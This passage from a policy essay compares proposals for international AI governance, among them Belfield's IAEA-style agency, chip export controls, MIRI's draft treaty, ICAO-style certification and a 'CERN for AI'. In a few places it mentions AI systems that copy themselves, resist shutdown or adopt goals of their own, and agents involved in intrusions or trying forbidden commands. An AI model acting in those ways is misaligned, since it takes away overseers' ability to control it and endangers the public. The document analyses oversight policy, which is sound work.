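Afina and Lewis object that governments do not agree on the danger. When states founded the IAEA, everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and they thought that talk of one drew attention away from people AI was already harming, such as ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepts that scientists have not settled how serious the threat is, and would have the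 agency start with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon. These tests would give governments results to argue about.

This is a good reason to begin testing, and the events of 2026 have made the worry about cyberattacks much less hypothetical than it was in 2023. It is a weaker reason to let a regulator forbid training runs, because the regulator would have to decide how much risk is too much, and governments can't determine that from test results alone.

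### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield divides the work between national regulators, who would license training, and an international agency, which would check that the regulators do this properly. The licensing rules would cover only frontier projects. He uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and expects governments to raise it over time so that it always covers only the largest runs. He estimates that the rules would affect between five and ten companies.

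At first, a company planning such a run would have to notify its government. As models became more dangerous, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. The case would describe what the company expected the model to be able to do, how it would prevent theft, and which tests it would run. Independent assessors would comment on it. In the final stage, the company could not start the run until the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low enough and approved it. Rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already require approval.

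During training, the regulator would receive reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips, and could halt any undeclared run. Evaluators would test the model during and after training. The company would need a second approval to release the model, and the regulator could ask for more tests or stronger protections before granting it.

The International AI Agency would write common safeguards and check that states and companies followed them. It would also promote research and share its benefits. It would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and kept to it. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and finally it would visit data centres. Belfield would limit those visits to the biggest sites, where inspectors might pick chips at random and check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. He expects this to take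 a long time; the IAEA needed thirteen years to reach its model agreement on full inspections.

Under this plan, national regulators, not the agency, would have the power to stop a training run. The agency would judge whether a country's regulators and companies met the common standard. That makes the plan easier for governments to accept than one in which foreign officials decide what an American company may train. But a government determined to approve a risky run could do so, and would face the consequences afterwards.

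Belfield copies the third task from the IAEA's statute. His agency would have to increase the contribution of frontier AI to "peace, health and prosperity" as well as guard against its dangers, and he says it would not try to prevent frontier development. It would help countries train specialists and obtain computing power, and it would support projects that use AI for public goods. This would give countries with no AI industry a reason to join, since inspections of other countries' data centres offer them little by themselves. But an agency that has to promote frontier AI may be slow to report that a particular project is too dangerous.

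Belfield's plan, written in September 2024, relied on a US executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government AI institutes that Belfield hoped would grow into the agency still work together, in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman and Hall also want to build on this network.

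### Access to chips as the reward

Governments need a reason to let inspectors in. Belfield proposes to give them one through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to states without safeguards. Countries that make advanced AI chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them, would sell large quantities only to states that met the agency's standards. A state that fell short would lose access until it complied.

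The plan needs only a few governments to start, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making AI chips. Many of these steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Buyers can't easily stockpile chips, since a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. Belfield would begin with a register of every advanced AI chip, which could need reports from as few as six companies. Later chips might confirm their own location, or stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence.

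Belfield also uses these physical bottlenecks to answer the objection that AI is only software. Afina and Lewis point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find. They argue that AI has no such ingredient and that the spread of open-source models makes it hard or impossible to contain. Belfield grants this for a finished model but says training is different because it takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of energy. He cites a forecast that the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people.

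The two sides mostly address different stages of AI development. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size, but they could not recall a model once its developer had published it. If Afina and Lewis are right about finished models, an agency trying to prevent harm would have to do most of its work before training ends. This supports Belfield's timing, but it also means the agency would have only one chance to stop each open-weight model.

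Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Export controls encourage smuggling and push excluded countries to build their own chip industries. Poorer and middle-income states may resent a club that decides who can have the technology, as many resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers. Countries that import many chips and have weak AI laws would be under the most pressure, and he names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China is the largest difficulty. Belfield thinks American fears of spying and Chinese anger at the existing export controls make an agency of US allies without China more likely, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected.

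Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and say that the agency has helped to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's. Belfield agrees, but some critics reject the model because they think the IAEA has failed. Its record is good if the aim was to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small, but certainly mixed if the aim was to stop any further country from getting the bomb, since India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. Whether a similar number of failures would be acceptable in AI inspection depends on how much harm one failure would do.

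### How few projects the agency would catch

Belfield thinks his plan protects research because almost nobody can afford a frontier training run. In 2024 a run cost between $10 million and $100 million, even with the price of the hardware spread over several years, and he expected the figure to reach tens of billions within a decade. Each leading company does only one or two such runs a year. University groups, start-ups and open-source projects could not reach the threshold.

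Training runs at university laboratories fall far below Belfield's threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same proposal describes sixteen as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. At that speed, the laboratory would need about 200 years to reach the threshold. The regulator would never contact a hospital that trains a program to read X-rays, or a biologist who predicts the shapes of proteins, on such a cluster.

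Refusing a licence could still harm researchers who had never applied for one, because many scientists adapt or study models that companies release rather than training large models themselves. If a government failed to meet the agency's standards, its universities would also find it harder to get large numbers of advanced chips, even for harmless work. Both effects would do much less harm than a general limit on research. Belfield's claim holds as long as the dangerous projects are also the biggest ones.

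### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* goes further than Belfield in asking governments to forbid some things altogether. It asks for an international agreement, with working means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

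The organisers leave the exact prohibitions to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples. Some are bans on uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it to kill without meaningful human control. Others are bans on developing systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human permission, or that people could not shut down at once if they lost control of them.

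Bans on uses would hardly affect research, but the bans on developing certain systems would, because a laboratory could break them with an experimental model it never meant to release. They would still affect far less research than a general limit on training, since a team could build a model of any size as long as it was not one of the banned systems. To enforce the rules, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems, and an independent technical body modelled on the IAEA. This is close to Belfield's arrangement, with a list of prohibitions added.

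Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will be able to copy itself. A developer might find out that it had built a forbidden system only when the system was already running. To prevent that, inspectors would have to test models repeatedly during training and stop while a model was still some way short of that ability, which again raises the question of who may halt a run.

The campaign's timetable was too ambitious. In late November 2026, legislators were still asking the General Assembly to start negotiations on a convention, and Guterres was asking for a framework within another year. The organisers had also set a more modest goal for 2026, which was a resolution or joint ministerial statement that would open treaty talks.

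### A treaty that forbids some research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the leading projects rather than license them. Its staff believe that human extinction is the likely result if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. On that view, an agency that promotes frontier AI under supervision would be overseeing work likely to end in extinction. Scher and colleagues accept that other experts are less pessimistic, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything.

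Proposals for a treaty limit on training predate MIRI's draft of November 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, under which human-level AI should not be built until the international community is confident it can control it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would build part of the limit into the hardware, so that chips could not carry out a training run above it. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance using less compute. MIRI's draft, with fifteen articles, is the most detailed of these texts and the only one that sets out restrictions on research as well as on training.

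Articles I to III set the aim and the institutions. Each party promises not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties must also prevent work that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how close a developer can safely get. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus, and the UN has no role in running it. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council employs the specialists and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

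**Article IV** limits training. Its main ceiling is a hundred times lower than the threshold at which Belfield would require a licence:

| Training compute | Rule in MIRI's draft | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | One week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; approved techniques only | Two years on 16 H100 chips to reach the top of the range |
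| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | A tenth of the limit for new models |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden without an exemption | DeepSeek-V3: 3 × 10²⁴; GPT-4: 2 × 10²⁵ |

For a run in the middle range, the developer hands over its code, gives the technical body's staff supervised access to its data, and waits for written permission from inspectors at the site. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. It can also exempt safe activities from the limits, and the draft lists medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling, and people would be allowed to keep using these models but not to improve them much.

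Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and parties normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. Inspectors and sensors at the facilities check what the chips are doing. If the chips' use cannot be determined, they must be switched off.

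Article VIII restricts research itself. MIRI's summary lists the main areas: training spread over many separate sites, faster or more efficient AI chips and ways to make them, and training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the computing power it needs. The technical body can put a topic under review and monitor the work, or it can prohibit the topic. If it prohibits a topic, nobody in a member country may do the research, help with it or share it. The article explicitly allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

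Scher and colleagues call this kind of rule "normally a bad idea" but include it because the limit on training would not last without it. They estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, work that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a university laboratory could do it in a week without telling anyone. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI's staff think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case. A single discovery could also suddenly make the limits ineffective.

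Article IX requires each government to set up an agency to enforce the research rules. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Officials would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check the code of approved training runs for new techniques, which would show that someone had been doing forbidden research.

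**Articles X to XV** cover enforcement, revision and withdrawal. Parties can demand inspections at short notice and have five days to answer an accusation. They can impose sanctions on a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. The technical body tests new models so that it can adjust the limits, and a conference reviews the treaty every three years. A party must give twelve months' notice to leave, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The others can use that time to make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

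### What the draft would mean for universities and hospitals

The rules would barely affect a medical team that trains a small program to find tumours in scans, because they expressly allow work on this subject and require no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. If the team wanted to train a much larger model, the technical body could exempt the work or presume approval, but the team would have to wait for that decision and depend on two rival governments not to overturn it.

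A university department's computers might bring it under the treaty even if its research did not. The draft treaty counts three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, as a cluster that needs monitoring, and many departments could come close to that. It also counts every supercomputer, so climate scientists and astronomers who share such machines with AI researchers would work under inspection. The technical body could limit how the chips exchange data or how precisely they calculate, to tell AI training from other work.

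The heaviest burden would fall on academic computer science. Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computing power, and has tested it only on a few chips, far below every limit on training. Belfield's regulators would have no reason to get involved, but Article VIII might prevent her from publishing the method or even continuing to work on it. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. AI researchers devote much of their work to new training methods, and a method that makes a chatbot cheaper to train may do the same for a program that reads scans.

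Hospitals would also go without better general-purpose models, because nobody could train them during the halt, which MIRI's staff think might last decades. Doctors could keep using today's models, and developers could still build narrow medical tools. MIRI's staff admit that the treaty gives up useful capabilities, but they think the sacrifice is worth it.

They also admit that a government could abuse a system that monitors computers and tracks researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. This argument persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. It gives other readers no reason to accept the surveillance.

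Because of the same disagreement, Belfield and MIRI's staff draw different lessons from the IAEA. Over several decades, a handful of countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite its inspections, and the world has survived. Belfield can accept a similar record because his agency is meant to reduce the risk from many projects, but MIRI's staff cannot, because they believe that one superintelligence built anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. That belief explains the low limits, the military strikes and the ban on research, which would be disproportionate if the only risk were criminals misusing a chatbot.

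The two plans are much closer in their early stages. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking their own AI hardware, opening secure lines between senior officials and telling each other in advance about major training runs. Belfield also starts with notification. Binding limits and bans on research would come only after both countries had tested ways to check them. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal again in July 2026, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and still wrote that the political will for the full treaty did not exist.

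## The case for common standards enforced by national governments

Belfield and MIRI's staff both borrow from nuclear safeguards, under which international inspectors visit plants directly. Civil aviation is also dangerous and international, but its UN agency writes rules and checks whether governments apply them. It cannot ground an aircraft or close an airline. Some scholars want to divide responsibility for AI in the same way, and in the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies made proposals that resemble this approach to varying degrees.

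### How aviation works

In late 1944 more than 50 governments met in Chicago to agree on how aircraft would fly between countries after the war. The United States wanted open competition. Britain feared that American airlines would take over, and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to Regroup Playbook, a newsletter that recommends the aviation model for AI, they never really settled this dispute, and pairs of countries negotiated landing rights between themselves. The technical committees reached agreement more easily, because no country stood to gain from incompatible weather reports or pilots' licences. The resulting Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which opened in 1947 and became a UN specialised agency later that year.

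ICAO's rules now fill 19 annexes to the convention. They consist of standards, which states are supposed to apply uniformly, and recommended practices, which are closer to advice. A government that does not want to follow a standard can instead notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. National authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, turn the annexes into law, license pilots, inspect airlines and punish violations.

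ICAO then audits the national authorities and publishes how far each state complies. If the auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines or airports, they can record a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot impose penalties, but other governments can, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains. The FAA assesses foreign authorities against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of a country that fails. China and the European Union have related rules. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones.

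The penalty applies to every airline in the country, including the careful ones, so they all have a reason to press their government to fix its regulator. Other states may also help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

Aviation also separates accident investigations from decisions about who should pay or go to prison. Investigators look for causes, and pilots, airlines and manufacturers report near misses as well as crashes without fear that a court will use the reports against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. Countries use the same categories for their reports, so the reports can be compared.

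According to Trager and colleagues, the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO was not solely responsible. Engines, radar and training improved enormously over those 75 years, and they attribute much of the safety to national regulators, airlines and airports. But the figures show that an industry can grow very fast under common rules.

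### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do for AI roughly what ICAO does for aviation. Under this arrangement, which they call jurisdictional certification, the organisation would write minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states that meet them, while each state would license and punish its own companies. Auditors would check that a country had adopted the right laws and that its regulator could enforce them. The second test comes from the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that rates countries on whether their measures against money laundering work in practice.

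The standards could require each government to issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the report's example. MIRI would forbid training above that level, while Belfield's threshold is a hundred times higher. Companies that train such models would also need a general licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. The third licence would be for operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, who could not rent computing power to anyone without a licence.

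Certified states would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse to import AI products, and goods that rely on AI, if any of the AI came from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling chips and other inputs to such countries. In the stricter version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Governments usually find it hard to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under the stricter version, the punishment would be automatic unless a government changed its law. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if one or two large markets left.

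Belfield also leaves licensing to governments, but his inspectors would eventually visit data centres. Trager's organisation would normally monitor a company only if its government asked for help, as a small state without specialists might. The national regulator would act as a "firewall" between the company's secrets and foreign officials.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether this organisation should belong to the UN, because the permanent members of the Security Council have fewer common interests in AI than in aviation. They also consider an independent non-profit and a partnership of governments, companies and charities, and suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

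### One laboratory in two countries

Suppose a company of forty people wants to train a model that designs enzymes for breaking down plastic, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a certified country, it first obtains a general licence, then sends the regulator a description of its method, data and hardware. The company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, such as whether the same model could design a toxin. The company rents chips from a licensed data centre, which reports the run, and the regulator can check that the run matches the description. Before release, the regulator may require the company to protect the model against copying and retraining, which would be difficult if the company published the model's weights. The company can then sell its model in every certified country. The international organisation audits the regulator and has no direct contact with the company.

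In an uncertified country, the same company could start immediately without asking permission. But licensed data centres abroad may not rent it computing power, and exporters in certified states won't sell it chips. If it trains the model anyway, certified countries will refuse the model and perhaps the enzymes too. This applies even if the company is as careful as one in a certified country, because certificates are given to countries. The company's only remedies are to move or to lobby its government.

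The scheme would barely affect a university group in a certified country whose training runs are far too small to need a licence. A similar group in an uncertified country might lose access to advanced chips, as it might under Belfield's plan. Much of the scheme's burden on harmless research would fall on small groups in uncertified countries.

The import ban would also be easier to evade for models than for aircraft, because people can download a model without going through customs. If a foreign chemist used an uncertified model to find a better enzyme, nothing in the enzyme would show that. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. Until they do, withholding chips will probably be more effective than banning imports.

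### What the heads of the AI companies proposed

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Abroad, he wanted a coalition of democracies to adopt compatible standards, share chips with one another, and deny chips to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the standards. He also backed a "global standards body" that summer, according to Regroup Playbook.

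On 12 September he published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Some companies have since begun to give evaluators the same access as staff. But evaluators still have no globally recognised benchmark, so two of them could examine the same model and justifiably reach different verdicts.

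Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the US government would oversee it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Companies would hand over new models 30 days before launch, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found serious risks. Reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling in the American market. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, saw merit in the idea, according to Fortune (2026). But it is the least international of the three plans. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that foreign companies have little reason to submit to American approval unless they want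 to sell in the United States.

Altman's July proposal for a US-led forum is closest to jurisdictional certification. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and those that broke the rules would lose access to frontier models and markets. *Global rules for artificial intelligence* reports that Altman drew on aviation standards as well as the IAEA. However, OpenAI and its rivals would supply the reward for following the rules, so a poor country's access to AI might depend as much on a few American companies as on its own regulator.

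Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to evaluate frontier models and verify states' commitments; and common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents. The ban would add little law by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method. It would matter more if it obliged governments to make companies test for the danger. Altman asked for shared ways to measure what models can do and how risky they are. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a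 single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027. The United States rejected any new global governance structure.

### Reporting incidents

The speakers at the Council agreed most closely on incident reporting. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, plus secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what their agents did, Xinhua reported.

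His company's experience is a good argument for such a system, because OpenAI failed to act on warning signs before the July intrusion. In aviation, airlines learn from one another's near misses. A similar system for AI might have shown those warning signs to people outside OpenAI, who had less reason to overlook them.

Aviation's incident-reporting rules would need some adjustment for AI. People generally know when two aircraft have nearly collided, but it is less obvious whether an AI agent that tries a forbidden command and fails has caused an incident. If companies must report every such attempt, regulators will receive more reports than they can handle, and if each company chooses what counts, the figures will not be comparable. Full records could also reveal private data or give attackers a new method. And a promise not to use reports in court must not let a careless company avoid compensating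 its victims. Still, incident reporting restricts no research, and governments could begin before they agree on what to forbid.

### Would common rules help research?

AI is acquiring a patchwork of agreements like the one aviation had before 1944. The International Chamber of Commerce has warned that differing national AI standards already raise the cost of doing business, according to Regroup Playbook. OpenAI or Google can afford the extra staff to repeat a safety test for several governments, but a start-up with one promising medical model may stay out of some countries, leaving patients there without it. Amodei also expects coordinated rules to be more effective and less burdensome for companies.

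The saving depends on governments accepting one another's tests. ICAO's standards are a minimum, and many countries add their own requirements. Trager and colleagues would allow the same for AI, so a developer could have to meet a global standard as well as the national ones. They mention a better approach from electrical engineering, where the international certification system forbids countries to repeat tests that another member has already done.

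Common standards would also mostly benefit developers who sell products. A mathematician who publishes a new training method seldom faces conflicting product rules, so a global standard helps her only if it replaces a harsher national one. Otherwise, it makes no difference or adds paperwork.

### Where the comparison with aviation strains

Delegates agreed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in little more than a month, partly because airlines had been flying for years and knew what worked, while AI developers are still working out how to test frontier models. In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit, but as of December 2026 no such organisation exists.

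Even a quick agreement might lock in the wrong rules. Amodei warns from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy that low-value requirements can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks are left out. Treaties and laws take much longer to revise than a company's policy. Trager's report suggests a private or mixed standards body because such a body could revise its rules faster, but notes that governments and the public may see it as less legitimate.

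It would also give more influence to the companies, which have most of the expertise. OpenAI already takes part in the main international committee on AI standards and in a US government consortium, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Two of the Trager report's co-authors worked for Microsoft. Such people have knowledge that regulators need, but even in good faith they may write rules that suit firms with large legal departments and hinder start-ups and open-source projects. The Washington think tank Brookings called the companies' offer to the G7 of a shared standards body obviously self-serving, but advised governments to accept it and make the standards enforceable. One safeguard would be to copy the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and business members equal votes.

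The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model two days before the United States did. Shared aviation standards did not require the Chinese regulator to wait for the American one, and an AI agreement should leave governments the same freedom.

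The hardest objection for anyone concerned with research is that aviation law mainly governs aircraft and the people who fly them. Engineers need no permission to test a wing in a wind tunnel or publish an equation. Regulators step in when a prototype is about to fly, because until then it endangers few people outside the laboratory. Amodei's proposed power to block a release follows this example and would leave most research alone, but it would not have covered the research model behind the July intrusion. Trager's proposed licences could have covered that model because they start before training. They also go beyond anything aviation has tried, so aviation's safety record is no evidence that a science can flourish when researchers need a licence for large experiments.

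A closer equivalent of take-off may be when a developer gives an experimental model tools and a connection to other computers. A rule that applied at that point would have covered OpenAI's tests, but would still let researchers study new training methods on isolated machines without a permit.

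## The case for an international body that shares AI research and access

Some proposals for an international body focus on what it could provide, rather than on limiting AI developers through licences, inspections and common standards. Some people want countries to fund a joint laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Others want an institution that gives countries with few AI chips access to computing time, models and training. Politicians and technologists in rich countries have done most to promote the laboratory, while China, many developing countries and UN officials press for access. Either could be set up without the other, and one version of the laboratory would share hardly anything.

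### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, had brought them together, but CERN is not part of the UN. Its 25 member states pay according to their national income and contribute somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year in total. Germany pays about a fifth of that but, like every other member, has one vote in the Council, which sets the budget and the research programme.

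Universities around the world build much of the equipment for CERN's experiments at their own expense and send staff to run it, so many scientists from non-member countries such as the United States work there. Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, in the public domain.

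This openness has political limits. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024, but kept its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, Russia.

CERN also shares computing power. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds AI projects, recommend CERN's computing network as a model for AI. They say it links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists almost immediate access to CERN's data. They think it works because the centres agreed on how to identify users, how to schedule jobs and who decides what, and because somebody paid for the hardware.

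### An open laboratory for AI

An AI centre along these lines would buy chips, let outside scientists propose experiments and publish the results. It would not prohibit any research. Academic researchers would gain most, because they cannot train the largest models and can study closed ones only as far as the companies allow. A public centre with no product to sell could investigate why AI agents adopt goals of their own, a behaviour that worried the UN's scientific panel after the Hugging Face intrusion.

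A budget the size of CERN's would be too small to train frontier models, though. Belfield expects a single frontier training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within a decade, many times what CERN spends in a year. CERN also had no commercial rivals to outbid it for staff. Unless governments paid far more than they do for physics, the centre would mostly study models that companies had already built.

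The UN may also be the wrong owner for a shared research centre. As Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak suggested a body like CERN, but Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a few countries and companies have most of the expertise. He would leave such a centre to like-minded, technologically advanced states, or to publicly funded companies and research institutes, and have the UN concentrate on technical standards and ethics. A small group could start sooner, but a laboratory owned by rich allies would do little for a researcher in Nairobi unless it admitted outsiders as readily as CERN does.

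Publication would also be harder than in physics. CERN can publish everything because nobody can build a weapon from the Higgs boson, the particle its scientists discovered in 2012. An AI centre might discover a training method that made dangerous models much cheaper to build. It could avoid some of this problem by working on safety tests or medical tools, but that would leave other useful research to the companies.

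### Hogarth's island

In 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor who went on to chair Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island" that would be much less like CERN. An international team would research superintelligence in a highly secure facility, and nothing from it would go on sale until the team had proved it safe. Demis Hassabis later supported a similar model, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). He called it a "CERN for AI" and said it would be the "best path for the final few years" of work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

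The CERN name is misleading, because CERN has never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator, and Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with it for decades. Hogarth wants to end a race, so his island makes sense only if nobody is racing elsewhere. Wasil explains that governments would have to ban this kind of research everywhere else and find anyone who ignored the ban. A university group in Toronto working on the same problem would have to join the island or stop. For everyone outside, the rule would be much like MIRI's proposed ban on building superintelligence, and governments would need similar inspectors to enforce it.

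Unlike a complete halt, the island would allow research to continue. The benefits of that research might be delayed rather than lost, and safety researchers could work directly with the systems they worry about. Wasil does not expect the arrangement to last forever. It might last 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on relations between the great powers, how much they spend on enforcement and how the technology develops.

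Throughout that time, the island would have to keep secrets from the countries that owned it. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up jointly by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, had its secrets stolen in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home, and they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A thief on the island might need only a copy of a model's weights and would not have to build a factory afterwards. Admitting thousands of visiting scientists, as CERN does, would make such a theft much easier.

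Secrecy would also make the science worse. At CERN, two separate teams using detectors of different designs found the Higgs boson, confirming each other's result. If the island's staff announced that a system was safe, nobody outside could legally build another one to check. Even if the island housed rival teams, they would share an employer and probably many assumptions.

It is also unclear who would control a superintelligence if the staff succeeded in building one. With one vote per country, as at CERN, small states could outvote the United States and China, and it seems unlikely that either would agree to that. If each had a veto, those two governments would decide for everyone. The host country could also send in soldiers. To guard against this danger, the 1946 plan for an atomic monopoly would have spread the plants among countries, so that a state that seized those on its own territory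 would not have them all. That would help less with AI, because a state may need to copy only one file. MIRI's staff fear that without a treaty a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence. The island might still leave control with a handful of people, but they would be officials who answer to more than one government rather than company executives.

### When a safeguard looks like denial

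Most countries have more immediate concerns than superintelligence. Gill and Dhar imagine two engineers, one in Lagos and one in London, both trying to forecast West African harvests. The engineer in London can run a new experiment every half hour, while the one in Lagos may wait days between attempts. A rule that made chips scarcer in Nigeria would widen that gap, even if it were written only with superintelligence in mind.

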